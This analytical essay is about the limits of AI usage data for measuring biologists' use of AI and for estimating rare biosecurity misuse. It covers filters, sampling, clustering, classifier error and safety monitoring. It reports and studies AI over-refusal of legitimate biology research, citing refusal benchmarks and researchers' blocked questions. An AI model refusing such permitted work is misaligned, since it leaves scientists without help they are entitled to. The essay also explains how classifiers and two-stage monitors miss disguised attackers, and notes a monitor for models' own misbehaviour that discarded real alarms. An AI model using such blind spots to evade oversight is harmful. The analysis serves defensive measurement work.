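Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. If a laboratory runs one on its own machines, the model's developer receives no record of the questions. If the laboratory pays another company to run the model, that company may have records, but the developer still doesn't. Data from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini therefore understates how much biologists use language models, and there is no good estimate of by how much. The missing usage probably includes an unusual amount of specialised and confidential work, because that is the work for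 which laboratories have most reason to set up an open-weight model.

Developers' usage data also leaves out specialised biology models, which makes biologists' use of AI look more like writing and coding than it is. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a database that includes models for creating proteins, drugs and genetic sequences. A smaller group predicts the properties of pathogens, such as how easily a virus spreads or whether it resists a drug. About 13% of the models in the database are general-purpose, which includes both the models underlying chatbots and broad biology models such as Evo 2.

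This gap may shrink as chatbots start to operate the specialised models. Claude Science connects to Evo 2 and to two models that predict the structures of biological molecules. But chat records measure such work poorly. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes a protein-design project in which Claude could spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target molecule, or roughly 2,500 hours on a high-end AI chip. A person could start a job of that size with one message. Anthropic later used Claude to speed up more than 30 open-source models about fourfold on average, and released the improved code. Laboratories can now run those models more cheaply without sending Anthropic anything.

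### How safeguards change the data

Safety filters also affect who appears in usage data. At launch, Claude Fable 5's filter caught almost all biology requests. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported an immediate backlash from AI researchers. Anthropic loosened the filter in August but still said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

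Individual biologists have described similar problems with other products. Stephen Francis, who studies the genetics of brain cancer at the University of California, San Francisco, told Mackenzie that Claude had refused some of his team's prompts about herpesviruses and brain tumours. Francis understood the reason for caution but said his team's work had nothing to do with biosecurity. He planned to keep using Claude Science.

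Other researchers got a complete answer from a competitor's model after a refusal. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe asking about a soap-like plant compound that helps remove human DNA from patient samples, which makes microbes easier to detect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, two of which Quick graded higher than Opus 5. Constantinides and Quick advised colleagues in affected fields to have a backup model. Their comparison used only one question, which Quick both wrote and graded, so it is weak evidence about which model is best for biology.

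Tests suggest that these cases aren't isolated. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and agent software on 61 legitimate analyses from published research. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%. Many of the tasks contained words such as "pathogen" or "toxin" that can set off a filter, so a typical biologist would probably meet fewer refusals. In *BioTIER* (2026), another test of refusals, most of the acceptable requests that cautious models refused were close to the boundary with risky ones. Usage data is therefore likely to be least complete in fields such as virology, where people most want to use it to judge a filter.

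A blocked biologist can respond in several ways, and each affects the data differently. Suppose a developer receives 10,000 biology requests in a month, including 1,000 from 100 virologists who send ten each. If a filter blocks all of the virologists' requests and no others, the developer would calculate that it blocks 10% of biology requests.

If 80 of the virologists leave, the filter blocks 200 of the next month's 9,200 biology requests, or about 2%. The rate falls because most of the people the filter affected have left, but the filter would seem to have improved. If all 100 virologists stay and try each question three times, the filter blocks 3,000 of 12,000 requests, or 25%. The filter and the scientists' needs are the same in all three cases.

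When virologists leave, a stricter filter also appears to harm legitimate users less. The decision described earlier depends on *L*, the number of legitimate requests the filter would block, and *L* excludes requests from people who have stopped asking, even though they would have liked an answer.

Rewording a query can change its subject label as well as the count. A virologist who removes a virus's name to avoid a false alarm may send a request that looks like general genetics. People with something to hide have an even stronger reason to be vague. The New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, some scientists had disguised the purpose of their research.

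Redirecting a request to another model keeps the request in the data but can make the data misleading. When Fable 5 passes biology questions to Opus 5, a table of requests by answering model could make it look as if biologists prefer Opus 5, even though many of them may have chosen Fable 5 and been unable to use it.

Special access can move experts out of the ordinary usage data. Professionals can apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program for models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic also provides *Claude Mythos 5.2* to vetted organisations, according to the model's page. If these organisations' traffic falls under business contracts, a study of consumers will miss it. As the programme grows, the biology questions left in the ordinary data could become simpler on average, and someone might wrongly conclude that experts were losing interest.

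A low rate of blocked requests can also hide a large effect on long projects. Wintermute and colleagues point out that one refusal can cause an agent's whole task to fail. If an analysis takes 30 steps and each has an independent 2% chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one block is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

The developer's records would show a block rate of about 2% per step, while nearly half of the scientists' projects ran into trouble.

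### Work that scientists keep to themselves

Scientists may also withhold their most valuable questions because they worry about who could learn from them. Tom Howarth reported on these concerns in *Science* in October 2026, and Research POP's summary of his article, *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), describes two disputes. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether work done with OpenAI's coding agent could have contributed to a result that OpenAI later announced. OpenAI investigated and said the work could not have contributed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, had shared unpublished drafts with Claude before Anthropic announced a new enzyme system similar to ones his group had studied for years. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts.

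Neither researcher claimed to have proof, and the disputes don't establish that either company used their work. But a promise not to train on conversations doesn't rule out analysing them in other ways. Howarth's article raises the possibility that combined data could reveal which problems scientists are working on, where they are stuck and which projects are close to a breakthrough. Small fields are particularly exposed because a few people who keep discussing an unusual problem can stand out. Clio's minimum cluster sizes reduce that risk in what Anthropic publishes, but they don't address scientists' worries about what the company itself could learn.

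The researchers in the article haven't stopped using AI, so these worries probably affect what scientists ask more than how many of them appear in the data. The gut-bacteria researcher might still ask a chatbot to fix her script, but discuss her unpublished enzyme only with colleagues or with a model on the laboratory's own computer. Usage data would then contain too much routine work and too little about new ideas. This may be another reason only 4.2% of the Claude sessions in Anthropic's study were about ideas and hypotheses, though nobody has measured how much scientists hold back.

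Anthropic's own research may add to these concerns. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported that the company had moved beyond computer-based biology and wanted to find treatments for rare diseases. A drug company that uses Claude may be sending its questions to a possible competitor, even if the contract prevents Anthropic from using them.

### The developers' interest in the results

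Developers decide which questions to study and which results to publish, and they have a financial interest in both decisions. They sell subscriptions to scientists, so evidence that scientists find AI useful is also advertising. Competition also gives developers a reason to keep usage data private, even when releasing it would benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged in its original paper on Clio that such data could reveal information about a company's users to its rivals. Data may therefore be missing for commercial reasons as well as to protect privacy.

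Claims about safeguards need particular care. According to *RefusalBench* (2026), developers now compete on having fewer false refusals but have no shared evidence to support their claims for scientific tasks. For example, outsiders can't fully interpret Anthropic's figure of an 85% cut in Fable 5's biology blocks, because it came from the company's own testing and gives no starting rate. The share of biology requests blocked could have fallen from 80% to 12%, or from 20% to 3%.

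The developers can reply that they also publish data and unflattering findings. Anthropic releases files from its Economic Index that outsiders can analyse, and in 2026 it launched a tool for exploring them. It admitted that Fable 5 wasn't suitable for professional biology, which could have driven customers away. It also wrote in a risk report that requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days would be unpopular and could seriously harm its business. OpenAI reported that many scientists in its pilot struggled with the time it took to check answers.

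This is a good reply to the charge that the companies publish only good news, but a weaker one to the concern that they choose which questions to answer. The admission about Fable 5, for instance, came in an announcement that the filter had improved and that a special-access programme was on the way. The share of biologists who stop using a product after a refusal would reveal more. A developer could calculate that share from its own account data, but has little commercial reason to publish a high number.

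### Checking against biology papers

Scientific papers provide a check that doesn't depend on any developer's records. *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that 17% of biology preprints (papers posted online before peer review) acknowledged using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Authors can acknowledge a language model whether they used a personal account, an employer's account or an open-weight model in the laboratory, so this check covers several of the gaps in usage data.

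The true rate of use is almost certainly higher than 17%. Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated use from changes in word frequency and found that by the end of 2025, 89% of open-access biomedical papers had an excess of words associated with language models. If the same were true of biology preprints, fewer than one in five preprints written with AI help would disclose it. That ratio is only a rough guide, because the two studies cover different papers and use different methods. But a third study, described in The Scientist's *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use*, also found that most articles with evidence of AI use didn't disclose it, whatever the journal's policy.

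Underreporting also makes the comparison with AlphaFold misleading. A scientist who bases a result on a predicted protein structure normally has to say where the structure came from, but one who asks a chatbot to shorten a paragraph can easily leave that out. If papers acknowledge the two kinds of tool almost equally often, language models are probably the more widely used in biology papers.

Kobak's results also support the finding that writing is a large part of scientists' use of AI. Language models had probably helped with 68% of paragraphs in discussion sections, where researchers interpret their results, compared with 32% in methods sections. The results don't show how much biologists use AI for reading or planning experiments, because those uses may not affect a paper's wording.

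Acknowledgements are a poor measure of trends in AI use because authors' disclosure habits can change quickly. Abrishami reported in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. That rise may reflect both more use and more openness about it. A similar jump in biology would be equally hard to interpret.

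Counting papers also misses unpublished work, including much of what drug companies do. And a share of papers can't be converted into a share of traffic, because one paper may have involved a single message to a model and another 10,000. The 17% figure is good evidence that biologists commonly use language models, but the missing value of *u* can't be calculated from it.

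## Estimating rare requests that border on misuse

When Anthropic introduced Clio, it warned that Clio finds only patterns shared by many conversations, so it is of little use for spotting rare behaviour, however serious the consequences. Anthropic also warned that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent. Both limits matter in biology, where a handful of people could do great harm.

Clio is better at detecting misuse that involves many accounts. In one case it found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, which Anthropic's staff traced to a network of automated accounts. None of the individual conversations broke the rules, so staff could detect the network only from the number of them. One person seeking help with a biological attack wouldn't create a pattern like that.

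Suppose a service handles a billion conversations a month, probably fewer than ChatGPT handles, and one in a million comes from someone who intends biological harm. That makes 1,000 such conversations a month. An analyst who tries to count them faces several independent problems.

### What an empty sample can rule out

The analyst draws a random sample of a million conversations and finds nothing dangerous. If the true rate is *p*, each conversation has a probability of 1 − *p* of being harmless, so the probability that all *n* conversations in the sample are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out a rate if it would produce an empty sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one for which

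(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is almost exactly *e*^(−*pn*). Since *e*⁻³ is about 0.05, *pn* must be about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

By the rule of three, if a sample of a million conversations contains no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million, or 3,000 dangerous conversations a month on this service. Outside researchers in Anthropic's 2026 pilot worked with samples of about 250,000, where finding none would mean there could still be up to 12,000 a month. Finding one case in a million would also leave a wide range, with a 95% interval of about 25 to 5,600 a month.

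*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that because so many people use these models, model behaviors that developers never saw in testing are likely to become prominent after release.

The rule of three applies to conversations, not people. If one person has 200 dangerous conversations in a month, a sample of one conversation in a thousand has only an 18% chance of including any of them.

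A bigger sample would help. To show that there are fewer than 50 dangerous conversations a month, the analyst would need to check 60 million conversations and find no dangerous ones. At Clio's 2024 price of about $49 per 100,000 conversations, this would cost roughly $29,000, and analysing all one billion of the month's conversations would cost about $490,000. A large AI developer could afford either. But the limit of 50 assumes that the analyst recognises every dangerous conversation in the sample, which a larger budget doesn't guarantee.

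### Minimum group sizes

Even if a sample contains dangerous conversations, the published results will probably leave them out. At a rate of one per million, a sample of a million contains one dangerous conversation on average. The probability that it contains exactly *j* of them is

*e*⁻¹ / *j*!,

which gives a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of one and an 18% chance of two. The chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. Anthropic hasn't published Clio's usual thresholds, but if a group needed ten conversations to appear, this one would almost never do so.

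Anthropic's published thresholds for other data are higher than ten. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) describes a measure of how much people use Claude for different tasks, which requires at least 100 observations per task, or about 0.0025% of traffic. The table converts this minimum and two from the Economic Index into monthly totals for a service with a billion conversations.

| Published data | Minimum | Equivalent rate | Conversations a month at that rate |
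|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, March 2025 | 15 conversations | 15 per million | 15,000 |
| Task measure used in research on jobs | 100 observations | 25 per million | 25,000 |
| Clusters of requests, September 2025 | 500 conversations | 500 per million | 500,000 |

An activity could therefore occur thousands of times a month and still be missing from all three. A larger sample would solve this if the minimum number of conversations stayed the same, but Anthropic also requires a minimum number of accounts. Ten thousand dangerous requests from one account would never appear, however large the sample. The minimums that protect a small laboratory's privacy would also hide a small group of attackers.

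Anthropic can see more than it publishes. Its safety staff use a version of Clio that has no minimum group sizes and doesn't remove clusters that contain private details. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic's edits affected 4.28% of the conversations in the Stanford researchers' sample, or about 43,000 per million, far more than a category that makes up one per million. The absence of a dangerous activity from published data is very weak evidence that nobody is doing it.

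### Where an unusual conversation ends up

Even without minimum group sizes, the analyst depends on Clio to put dangerous conversations together. Clio groups conversations with k-means, an algorithm that reduces the total squared distance of each conversation from the center of its group. A few unusual conversations add little to that total, so splitting a large ordinary group often reduces it more than giving the unusual conversations their own group.

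*Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) illustrates this with a long group of points and a few outliers. When set to find two clusters, k-means splits the long group in half instead of separating the outliers.

A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 10,000 ordinary conversations lie evenly along a line one unit long, and ten unusual ones lie together at a distance *d* from its middle. Cutting the line in half reduces the total squared distance by 625. Giving the unusual conversations their own cluster reduces it by about 10*d*². The second option is better only if

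10*d*² > 625,

which means that *d* must be more than 7.9. The unusual conversations would have to be nearly eight times as far away as the whole ordinary group is long.

More clusters make this easier. In an example from *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017), k-means with three clusters failed to separate two small groups from a large one. With six, it found both small groups and divided the large one into four. In the calculation above, once the algorithm has cut the line into ten pieces, cutting one of them again saves only about 0.6, so the ten unusual conversations get their own cluster if they are more than a quarter of a unit from the nearest centre.

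Clio can use many thousands of clusters, so it should do much better than the first calculation suggests. But real summaries differ in many ways at once instead of lying along a line, so extra clusters shrink the distances much more slowly. The ten conversations must also resemble each other to form their own cluster. Ten people with harmful aims might ask about ten different subjects, and each conversation would then be grouped with the ordinary questions closest to it.

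Suppose a cluster about gut microbiology contains 99 ordinary conversations and one dangerous one. The model that names the cluster reads 50 of the 100 summaries, so it has an even chance of seeing the dangerous one. The model is instructed to choose a name that fits most of the summaries and not only one or two, so it would probably choose something like "Explain gut microbiology and digestion", and the dangerous conversation would be left out of the count. But Clio tends to emphasise the worst conversations, so the model might instead choose an alarming name, which would make the 99 ordinary conversations look dangerous and the count too high.

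Averages can also hide a single concerning conversation. Anthropic had a model score conversations for safety concerns from 1 to 5, then compared each cluster's average with the results of its safety classifiers. If 99 conversations score 1 and one scores 5, the average is 1.04. To keep its chart readable, Anthropic left out clusters with averages below 1.75, so a cluster of 100 conversations, each scored either 1 or 5, would appear only if at least 19 scored 5. Safety staff could instead look for individual conversations that score 5, but their results would depend on how accurate the scores are.

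### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the developer runs a classifier on every conversation instead of relying on samples or clusters. The classifier catches 95% of dangerous conversations (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It catches 950 of the month's 1,000 dangerous conversations, but it also flags almost a million of the other 999,999,000, so only about one flagged conversation in a thousand is dangerous.

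The table shows how the same classifier would perform if dangerous conversations were more common.

| True rate | Real cases caught a month | False alarms a month | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500,000 | 990,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950,000 | 999,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95,000 | 999,900 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 950 | 999,999 | 0.1% |

Overall accuracy is a useless measure here, because this classifier is 99.9% accurate and a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9999% accurate. If one conversation in a million is a real case, the false-positive rate would have to be about a thousand times lower, at roughly one in a million, for half of the flags to be correct. By the rule of three, the developer would need to test the classifier on about three million harmless conversations without a single false alarm to show that its false-positive rate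 was that low.

Companies that measure other rare content have the same problem. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. They calculate that if 0.1% of views go to these posts, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. Recall matters less because missing 5% of the real cases can lower the estimate by only 5%, while false positives can double it or multiply it by a thousand. Pinterest therefore adjusts its model's instructions mainly to reduce false positives, as long as recall stays high enough.

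OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that because such events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly, and that it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall. A false-positive rate of one in 10,000 could produce a figure of 0.01% even if there were no real cases. Yet 0.01%, or 100 per million, is a hundred times the rate of dangerous conversations in the example.

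### Correcting for the false alarms

If the analyst knows how often the classifier makes mistakes, she can subtract the expected false alarms. Epidemiologists have done this with medical tests since 1978, when Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula. Let *q* be the share of all conversations that the classifier flags, *p* the true prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. The flags consist of real cases that it catches and harmless conversations that it wrongly flags, so

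*q* = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

In the example, the classifier flags 1,000.949 conversations per million, and the exact false-positive rate is 1,000 per million. The formula gives

(1,000.949 − 1,000) / 0.949 = 1 per million,

which is correct. But the analyst has to know *f* almost perfectly. The table shows what happens if her value for *f* is wrong by a hundredth of its size.

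| False-positive rate she uses | Estimated rate per million | Estimated dangerous conversations a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.099% | 11.5 | 11,500 |
| 0.100% | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 0.101% | −9.5 | −9,500 |

The last result is impossible. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that a negative estimate means the assumed error rates don't fit the observed data. But a wrong value for *f* can also give a plausible estimate, like the 11,500 in the first row, and the analyst then has no sign that *f* is wrong.

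She could measure *f* by running the classifier on conversations she already knows are harmless. With 100,000 of them, she would expect about 100 false alarms, give or take 20. That uncertainty would give her estimate of 1,000 a month a margin of error of about 200,000. Reducing the margin to 1,000 would take more than four billion harmless conversations, or over four months of the service's entire traffic. She would also have to be sure that none of them was dangerous, which would require already being able to tell dangerous conversations from harmless ones.

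The formula for the estimate's variance shows why the false-positive rate matters so much. If the analyst classifies *n* conversations, tests recall on *m* known dangerous ones and tests the false-positive rate on *v* known harmless ones, the variance is approximately

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *r*(1 − *r*)*p*²/*m* + *f*(1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)²/*v*] / (*r* − *f*)².

When dangerous conversations are rare, uncertainty about recall adds very little because its term contains *p*², which is close to zero. The term for false positives contains (1 − *p*)², which is close to 1, so uncertainty about false positives remains almost in full.

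This problem has affected medical studies of much more common conditions. Edwards and colleagues describe 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve of them, or 5.3%, tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could easily have been near zero or several times higher. Most of the uncertainty came from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from tests of only 32 people without HIV.

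A better-known case is the April 2020 survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. Fifty of 3,330 people tested positive, and the test had wrongly flagged 2 of 401 samples known to be negative. The researchers estimated that 2.75% of the county had antibodies, with a 95% interval from 2.01% to 3.49%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) recalculated the result to account more fully for the uncertainty in an error rate based on only two false positives. The estimate fell to 1.89%, with an interval from 0.09% to 3.51%.

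*Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) reports that when the false-positive rate was estimated from 371 samples, all but one of the methods it compared gave an interval for prevalence that included zero. The survey team later gathered results from 3,324 negative samples, a reasonable solution for a condition that affected one or two people in a hundred. The problem is much harder for a developer looking for one conversation in a million, a rate at least 10,000 times lower.

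### The same words from different people

Even a classifier that never misread a conversation could correctly count only the requests that border on misuse, not the dangerous ones, because conversations often don't show why people are asking.

A student, a vaccine researcher and an attacker could all use the same sentence to ask how a certain virus gets into human cells, and no analysis of that sentence alone could tell them apart.

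A standard rule of probability shows how much the wording can reveal:

odds after reading = odds before reading × *k*,

where *k* is how many times likelier an attacker is to use those words than other people who ask about the subject. If one in a million of those people is an attacker and everyone uses the same words, *k* is 1 and the odds stay at one in a million. Even if an attacker were 100 times likelier to phrase the question that way, about 9,999 in 10,000 of the people who did so would be harmless.

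More context can help distinguish an attacker from a student, because the attacker may reveal a motive in another message or ask a series of questions that makes little sense for a student. OpenAI says signs of risk can be subtle and spread across messages that otherwise look ordinary. It has developed a way for ChatGPT to consider these signs, but only for self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology.

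Published usage data lacks most of this context. Clio summarises one conversation at a time, and each of Anthropic's pilot studies drew a separate random sample, so nobody could follow a person from one study to the next. Anthropic also acknowledges that Clio might fail to detect misuse spread across several models. If an attacker asks Claude one question, ChatGPT another and an open-weight model a third, no developer has all three questions.

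People who hide their purpose also make recall hard to measure. A developer can test its classifier on attackers it has already caught or on examples its staff have written, but not on attackers who went unnoticed. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of open requests and 10% of disguised ones. If half of the dangerous requests are disguised, its true recall is 52.5%, even though tests on open requests show 95%. The missed requests would probably come from more careful attackers, who may also be more capable.

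The earlier decision about a stricter filter depended on comparing *L*, the number of legitimate requests it would block, with *D*, the number of dangerous ones. Often only the asker's purpose determines whether a request is legitimate or dangerous, so a count of requests that border on misuse gives *L* + *D*. If *L* is a million, an increase in *D* from zero to fifty raises the total only from 1,000,000 to 1,000,050.

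### When a tiny share seems to mean a small risk

Someone defending a permissive filter might argue that if only one conversation in a million is dangerous, the risk must be negligible. But the expected harm also depends on what happens after the model answers:

expected harm = *D* × *s* × *v*,

where *s* is the chance that an answer leads to an attack that wouldn't otherwise have succeeded, and *v* is the harm such an attack would cause. The product *s* × *v* is *h*, the average harm from answering a dangerous request.

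With 1,000 dangerous requests a month, *D* is 12,000 a year. If one answer in ten million leads to an attack that kills 1,000 people, the expected toll is 1.2 deaths a year. If one in 100,000 leads to an attack that kills a million people, the expected toll is 120,000 deaths a year. In these invented examples, the expected harm differs by a factor of 100,000 even though the share of dangerous conversations is one in a million in both.

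Usage data provides almost no evidence about *s* because it doesn't show what people do after a conversation, but experiments can provide some. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models greatly improved beginners' results on biology tasks at a computer, often to an expert's level or beyond. The models' safeguards did little to stop them. The study didn't test whether this improvement carries over to a physical laboratory, so it can't provide a value for *s*, but its results make it harder to assume that *s* is negligible.

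As with science, growth in other kinds of use can lower the share of dangerous conversations. If ordinary use doubled, that share would drop to about one in two million, but there would still be 1,000 dangerous conversations a month.

A tiny share of use is better evidence of a small problem when the harm has a natural limit. One spam message does little damage, so if spam makes up a millionth of use, it is probably a small problem. The damage from the worst biological attacks has no comparable limit.

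### When many flags seem to mean a large risk

Someone arguing for a stricter filter might make the opposite mistake. A headline could accurately report that a developer flagged a million conversations in a month for possible links to biological weapons. But the classifier in the example would produce about 1,000,000 flags if there were no dangerous conversations, and about 1,000,950 if there were 1,000. The number of false alarms would typically vary by about 1,000 from month to month by chance, so no one could reliably tell the two cases apart from the monthly total.

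Growth in the number of flags is also weak evidence of more attackers. False alarms aren't spread evenly across subjects. If virology makes up about 0.4% of all conversations, an average false-alarm rate of 0.1% could mean that the classifier flags a quarter of virology conversations and almost nothing else. A flu outbreak that doubled the number of virology conversations would then raise the number of flags from one million to two million without any new attackers.

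Pinterest treats sudden increases as suspect for similar reasons. Dobi and colleagues report that changes in the mix of topics and unclear cases often move the daily figures more than sampling error does. When an alert goes off, Pinterest relabels the same posts and has experts check the ones that affected the result most.

Experts usually find that even the posts it wrongly flags come close to breaking a rule, so a rise in false positives still suggests that users are seeing worse content. That reasoning doesn't apply to biology, where the material closest to breaking a rule includes vaccine research and studies of how to treat poisoning. Some false positives have nothing to do with danger. For example, Anthropic's classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons.

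Flags are more useful for finding cases to investigate than for estimating how common misuse is. Anthropic describes Clio's results as a starting point, and its staff review suspicious clusters before banning any accounts. If a reviewer confirms that one flag in a million came from someone planning an attack, that case matters a great deal, even though the other flags are little help in estimating how many more there are.

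### What the counts can still establish

Usage data can still show that some behaviour is uncommon. The number of real cases that a classifier catches can't exceed its total number of flags, so the true prevalence can't be higher than

*q* / *r*.

With 1,001 flags per million conversations and a recall of 95%, the true rate is at most about 1,054 per million, or 0.1%. Even if recall were only 10%, the limit would be about 1%. A claim that 5% of conversations are attempts to build biological weapons would be wrong unless the classifier missed nearly all of them. Usage data is much more precise for ordinary subjects. If 1% of a random sample of a million conversations are about a subject, the sampling error is only about 0.02 percentage points.

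The same data also gives a good estimate of how many legitimate conversations a filter would block. If the developer blocked all million conversations the classifier flagged in a month, at least 99.9% of them would be legitimate, whether 1,000 were dangerous or none were. The developer therefore knows *L* to within about a tenth of a percent, even though it can't tell from the total whether *D* is zero or 1,000. It could then check what those legitimate users were asking about and how many of them stopped using the product.

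Once the developer knows *L*, it can calculate how harmful a dangerous request would have to be to justify the filter. The filter blocks 95% of dangerous conversations, and *c* is the average harm from blocking a legitimate one.

| Dangerous conversations a month | Legitimate conversations blocked for each dangerous one | The filter is worth it if *h* is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1,050 | 1,050 × *c* |
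| 50 | about 21,000 | 21,000 × *c* |
| 1 | about 1,050,000 | 1,050,000 × *c* |

The developer can't determine from usage data which row applies. But if engineers halved the false-positive rate without lowering recall, every figure in the last two columns would also halve. The developer could measure that improvement from its own traffic, and legitimate users would benefit whether there were 1,000 dangerous conversations a month or none.

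## Adding what safety monitoring shows

Developers also keep records of their searches for misuse. Usage researchers sample conversations, discard small groups and never learn whose conversations they counted. Safety teams screen all or most of the traffic, and can examine a single conversation and trace it to an account. They therefore won't miss a case because the sample was too small or the case belonged to a group below the minimum size. They still have to deal with false alarms and with people who conceal their purpose.

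### From a flag to a banned account

A check that runs on every conversation has to use little computing power. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system whose first check is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal calculations as it answers. The probe passes exchanges that look suspicious to a more powerful classifier. The whole system adds about 1% to computing costs. Anthropic has also run more powerful classifiers offline to find attempts to get round its safeguards.

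People investigate some of what the classifiers flag. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes using both automated systems and human reviewers. OpenAI can suspend accounts and, in the worst cases, notify the police.

Reviewers can also use an account's history, which published usage research leaves out. According to *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, OpenAI concluded that someone making a biological weapon would need weeks or months of help from a model, so it looks for long patterns of misuse rather than trying to block every worrying question. Suppose the gut-bacteria researcher asks how a toxin damages the gut and a classifier flags her question. A reviewer who sees months of earlier questions about fibre will probably dismiss the flag.

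Reviewers can't read everything, though. If a service produced a million flags a month and each took five minutes to check, the work would occupy more than 500 full-time staff. A second classifier that dismissed 99.9% of the false alarms would leave about two weeks' work for one person. But it would also dismiss some real cases. If the first stage catches 95% of dangerous conversations and the second keeps 80% of those, the system's recall is

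0.95 × 0.80 = 76%.

This loss can be large. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi (2026), discusses test results for the two-stage monitor Anthropic uses to look for misbehaviour by its own models. The second stage cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real alarms. The tests didn't concern biology, but they show why a short list of confirmed cases may reflect a strict second stage as much as a lack of misuse.

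### Clio's safety mode

Anthropic lets only a few staff see results from the safety version of Clio, which has no minimum group sizes. It also runs this version on some API traffic, excluding trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude select conversations about American politics and voting, then ran Clio on those alone. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules prohibit. The same approach could help in biology. If a classifier first selected conversations about virology, unusual ones would no longer be mixed in with millions of recipes and programming questions.

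Anthropic also used its model's 1-to-5 concern scores to check its safety classifiers. Across clusters, the average concern score and the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged had a correlation of 0.71, so concern scores account for about half (0.71²) of the variation in flag rates.

Clusters where the two measures disagreed pointed to possible mistakes. The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, probably because CVs contain a lot of personal information. They also flagged harmless questions about computer security and choosing a profile picture. They often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for extremely sexual and violent fiction, and 31% in a cluster of role-play on sensitive themes. Those percentages would be recall figures if every conversation in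 the clusters broke the rules, but recall could be higher if some were harmless.

None of the published examples is biological. Biology may also make up so little of the sample that the classifiers could fail on all of it with little effect on the correlation.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. Anthropic treated the concern score as correct, so the comparison would miss any mistake that the scoring model and the classifiers shared. Cluster averages can also agree even when the classifier flags the wrong conversations. If ten of a cluster's 100 conversations are harmful and the classifier flags ten harmless ones instead, the flag rate looks right although the classifier caught none of the harmful ones. The correlation is useful for finding subjects that need a closer look, but it doesn't measure how many harmful conversations the classifiers catch.

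### How often biology filters step in

Anthropic's main protection against biological misuse is a set of constitutional classifiers, so called because a written list of rules defines what they should block. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and intended them to block only a narrow class of content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports how often a newer version refuses requests in real traffic.

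Claude Fable 5 had a much broader filter at launch. Anthropic gave a combined rate for all the protected topics, including cybersecurity. Outside testers also measured the filter, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects some of their results.

| Figure | Share of what | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Real traffic | Refusals, whether justified or mistaken | *Constitutional Classifiers++* |
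| Under 5% | Fable 5 sessions, all topics | Sessions in which a safeguard was triggered | Anthropic |
| About 8% | Tasks in a test by Artificial Analysis | Tasks passed to a weaker model, mostly science questions | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| Nearly 100% | Biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by Vals AI | Refusals | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |

The first two figures come from real use, but they record only what the classifiers did, not how many of the blocked users meant harm. The last two come from standard tests of ability, so nearly all of those blocks were mistakes in the sense that the tester had no harmful purpose. These figures can't show how often real users were blocked, because real users ask a different mix of questions.

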